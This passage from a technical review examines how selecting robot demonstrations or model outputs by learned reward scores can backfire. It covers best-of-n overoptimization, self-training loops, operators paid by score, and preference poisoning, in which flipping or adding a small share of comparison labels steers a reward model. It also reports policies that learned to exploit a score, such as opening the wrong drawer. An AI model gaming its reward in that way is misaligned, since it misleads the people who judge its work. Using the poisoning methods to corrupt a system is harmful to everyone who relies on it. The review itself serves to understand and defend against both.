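Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ measures how quickly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows slowly with $n$, the gain declines gradually after the peak. If the peak is at $n = 100$, then 92% of the gain remains at $n = 1{,}000$, and the gain reaches zero only when $n$ is about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

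Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond a certain length. Random noise alone would not produce the decline. It causes the optimizer's curse, but if the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection still raises true quality on average.

### How strict a filter is

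If a filter keeps $k$ of $m$ recordings, the kept set has a KL divergence of $\log(m/k)$ from the pool, which allows a rough comparison with best-of-$n$ sampling.

| Filter | KL divergence | Best-of-n with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 of 300 | 1.10 | $n \approx 7$ |
| Top 30 of 300 | 2.30 | $n \approx 26$ |
| Top 100 of 30,000 | 5.70 | $n \approx 800$ |

Most filters described so far therefore apply fairly mild selection. The last row covers a team that collects a hundred times as much data but still trains on only 100 recordings.

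Selection can return only what is already in the pool. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that, in best-of-n sampling, finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how many samples are drawn. Suppose one recording in 1,000 is bad but gets a very high score by mistake. A pool of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A pool of 30,000 will contain about 30, which will make up about 30% of the training set if the filter keeps the top 100 recordings, but only 0.3% if it keeps the top third.

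### When stricter selection lowers quality

A correct answer wins best-of-n only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out what follows if both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with averages $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. Stricter selection first helps and then hurts if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The turning point $n^\star$ roughly satisfies

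$$\log n^\star = \frac12 \left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the averages are one point apart, the turning point is about 260 when the standard deviations differ by 0.3, but only about 7 when they differ by 0.5.

The same thing can happen in a filter. Suppose half the recordings in a pool are good, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half are bad, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top 55% lowers the share of bad recordings from 50% to 37%. Keeping only the top 16% brings that share back to 50%, and keeping only the top 4.5% raises it to 75%. A policy trained on what a very strict filter keeps would then learn mostly from bad recordings, even though good ones score higher on average.

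Yano and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. They used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and wrong answers often had lower but more variable scores. Scores for robot demonstrations might behave similarly, since there are more ways to do a task badly than well, but each pool needs to be checked for this pattern.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n with an imperfect reward can get worse once $n$ passes a critical value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four patterns as $n$ grows: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Noisy labels can cause an early decline. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that when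 25% of the labels were wrong, quality fell once $n$ exceeded 16.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026) had a simulated robot arm choose among noisy copies of a cloned policy's action, using a reward learned from comparisons. On a drawer-opening task, taking a single noisy action at each step gave a return of 755. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates lowered the return to 530 when the reward was learned from 500 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action for every number of candidates they tried.

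Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, put deliberate errors into a simulator that scored candidate actions. Across 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An error-free scorer reached 49.8%. The clear failures were in cases the researchers chose because they showed the effect. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, but each figure is based on only ten attempts.

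These robots choose a new action every few steps, and each choice changes what the robot faces next. One bad choice can lead to a state where the score is even less reliable. A filter selects once from finished recordings, so its errors do not build up in this way.

As in the cases of reward misidentification, held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem. Bakshi and Bose tested one reward that ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 among the candidates it was used to choose from. They also labelled pairs themselves without seeing the returns, and when a labeller had a preference, it matched the true order 97.6% of the time. A reward fitted to 300 of these labels was the most accurate, at 97% on held-out pairs, but it performed worst. A planner that weighted candidates steeply by this reward never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the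 cloned policy alone opened it in all ten.

Further tests pointed to the 55 pairs that the person had marked "can't tell". When the researchers used the true return to label every pair, including those 55, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. When they left the 55 out and labeled the rest by true return, it never opened. A "can't tell" option keeps guesses out of the data, but strict selection may depend on the close comparisons it leaves undecided.

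### Corrections that help

Choosing less strictly is the simplest correction, and Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that shows how much protection it gives. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scoring errors across the pool. If a filter keeps $k$ of $m$ recordings, the gain in average true return can differ from the gain in average score by at most

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{m}{k} - 1}$$

The square root is 1.4 for the top third, 3 for the top tenth and 17 for the single best of 300. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.65 with true return, then $\sigma_e = \sqrt{1 - 0.65^2} = 0.76$. Keeping the top third raises the average score by 1.09, and errors can account for at most 1.07 of that, so even in the worst case the selected recordings are no worse on average than the pool. Keeping the top tenth raises the average score by 1.76, but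 errors could account for as much as 2.28, so the selected recordings could be worse on average than the pool. This worst case is unlikely because the errors would have to raise the scores of exactly the recordings that the filter selects.

The bound also leads to a different weighting rule. The weights with the best guaranteed gain grow in a straight line above a cut-off $c$:

$$w_i \propto \max\big(0,\; \hat S(\tau_i) - c\big)$$

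In the earlier example of ten demonstrations, setting $c = 3$ puts 20.8% of the weight on the bad demonstration, about the same as exponential weights with $\beta = 1$. But the effective number of demonstrations is 5.5 instead of 2.6, because the top demonstration no longer dominates. Huang and colleagues use weights of this kind for language models and prove that quality then does not decline as $n$ grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) moves between this cautious rule and best-of-n, depending on how common extreme scores are.

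Changing the shape of the weights did not fix the robot planner, which still failed on the drawer when the linear weights were steep. It worked much better once Bakshi and Bose set the steepness by checking the score directly. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and counted how many the score put in the same order. They then used that share to estimate the correlation between score and true return, applying the relation from the brightness example in reverse. The corrected planner kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on two tasks, but it lost some of the benefit on a task where strict selection would have helped.

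That test ranked the 100 pairs by true return. When the person who had labelled the training comparisons ranked the check pairs instead, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, because the check could not reveal a bias that the person shared with the score. When the other researcher ranked them, it opened in all ten. A team checking a filter should therefore ask someone who did not supply the original comparisons to rank the pairs.

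New comparisons help most when they cover the candidates that selection favours. With a budget of 500, spending half on the planner's own behaviour raised its return from 504 to 834. Simply collecting more comparisons pays off slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any of them can answer the question, $M$ comparisons can support an average gain of at most

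$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2M)}$$

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. In their experiments with language models, the best achievable gain did grow roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, including when about a third of the labels were wrong.

Other corrections have had mixed results. Khattar and colleagues sampled actions with exponential weights instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which raised safe completion by about four points for two kinds of scoring error and by one point for a third. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, and in Bakshi and Bose's experiments the disagreement among models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

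### Training on a model's own best answers

Best-of-n generates $n$ answers for every one it returns. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that several groups have therefore trained models to produce answers like the selected ones with a single sample. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe one version in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a learned reward is used to select the best one, the model trains on the selected answers, and the cycle repeats.

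This is the most widely deployed method related to demonstration filtering. The selection and supervised training are much the same, but the model generates every candidate, so the next pool depends on what the reward selected from the last one. Recorded demonstrations lack this feedback because people produced them before any reward scored them.

Repeating the cycle makes the selection much stricter. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that one answer scores below $x$. The best of $n$ independent answers scores below $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers perfectly, the second round gives $F(x)^{n^2}$ and the third $F(x)^{n^3}$, so three rounds of choosing the best of 10 amount to choosing the best of 1,000. Real training is less exact and may also lead the model to write answers unlike any in the first pool. PAIL's learned reward followed true quality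 much less closely on behaviour from outside its demonstrations, even though the method added its own best attempts to those demonstrations.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2*, their paper on Meta's language models, that they Initially selected answers only from the previous version's samples, up to the third version of the chat model. The model kept improving overall but lost some abilities. For example, the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry. They then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They report that this largely solved the problem, but give no figures. They also kept collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers to keep the reward accurate on those answers.

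A model can forget how to rhyme even if every score is correct. This can happen when few of the selected answers are poems, or when the selected poems rhyme badly, because the model then trains on few good rhymes. A strict filter on recorded demonstrations can similarly remove every example of an unusual starting position. A team can restore the discarded recordings, but a model that has lost an ability no longer produces good examples of it. Teams that train a model on its own outputs can partly guard against this by keeping older samples.

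Later models were trained with this method alongside others. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes typically sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt and choosing the best with a reward model, over several rounds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a variant in which DeepSeek's researchers sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem and kept the correct ones, producing about 600,000 training examples. This variant requires checking answers, which is much easier in mathematics than in robotics. For the reinforcement-learning stage of a related model, the researchers avoided learned neural rewards because the model might exploit them.

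Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their drawer-opening policy against Robometer's score. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, which someone tracking only the success rate would have missed. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, training against Robometer increased those failures from 8% of attempts to 24%. A loop that clones its own top-scoring attempts could have the same problem, since wrong-drawer attempts score well above the average failure.

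### Corrupted comparisons

Random mistakes in the comparisons weaken a learned reward fairly slowly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a well-known language-model dataset. Halving the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers took about 16% wrong labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The earlier formula for random flips gives a similar figure, 25%. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

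A small number of deliberate changes to the preference data can have a large effect. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well an attacker could raise or lower the score of a chosen outcome by reversing a small share of the preference labels in control tasks, recommendations and language-model responses. Results varied a lot between settings, but in the most extreme case, changing 0.3% of the comparisons worked every time. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), adding corrupted pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original data was enough to steer what a language model wrote about a chosen subject.

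So few comparisons can matter because a dataset usually contains little information about any one kind of behaviour. If only ten of 1,000 comparisons involve a certain way of grasping the nut, those ten largely determine how the reward scores it. Reversing all ten changes 1% of the data and hardly affects overall accuracy, so a check on held-out comparisons would probably not reveal the change. A filter using that reward could then fill the training set with that grasp, but only if the pool already contains it. Someone who can supply recordings as well as comparisons could add the grasp to the pool.

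The defences tested so far offer partial protection. Wu and colleagues found that established defences against other kinds of data corruption had limited effect at best. *Best-of-Venom* found no way to reliably detect the corrupted pairs either, but training the reward and the language model on separate data reduced the damage. *PoisonBench* tested 22 language models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant.

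Knowing who gave each answer helps more. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a trust value for each judge along with the reward. A judge who always gives the opposite answer gets a negative value, and the method reverses that judge's answers and learns from them. A judge who does so some of the time gets a value near zero. In a simulated test with three reliable judges and one misleading one, the method found the right solution in every run, while a standard version did so in 16% to 39% of runs. However, the method needs most judges to be reliable. Reversing the reward and every trust value together gives the same predictions, so the comparisons alone cannot show which judges are honest.

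### Paying demonstrators by score

A company that buys demonstrations might pay more for high-scoring recordings to get better ones, but this gives operators a reason to learn what the score rewards. If it favours short recordings, an operator can earn more by skipping the pause that lines up the nut with the rod, which takes no practice, instead of spending weeks becoming more skilful. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why strong pay incentives for the parts of a job that are easy to measure draw effort away from the parts that are hard to measure.

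Such a payment scheme removes the main protection of a recorded pool, which is that it contains only the errors that happened to occur. Operators who know how the score works can produce new recordings that exploit it, much as reinforcement learning does. The score loses accuracy even if nobody intends harm. For example, if bright images score well and every operator buys a lamp, brightness no longer indicates skill.

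There seems to be no published case of paid operators exploiting a learned score that filters robot demonstrations. The closest evidence in the robot studies concerns raters rather than operators. Brown and colleagues suspected that some of their paid raters clicked at random to finish sooner. The risk is therefore predicted from operators' incentives, and it depends on whether they can see their scores and how much of their pay is at stake.

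Paying operators a flat rate, plus a bonus based on blind review of a random sample of each operator's recordings, would give them much less reason to study the score. Fitting the reward only after collection has ended would also help, although operators who expect to be hired again may still learn what scores well by seeing which of their recordings the company kept.
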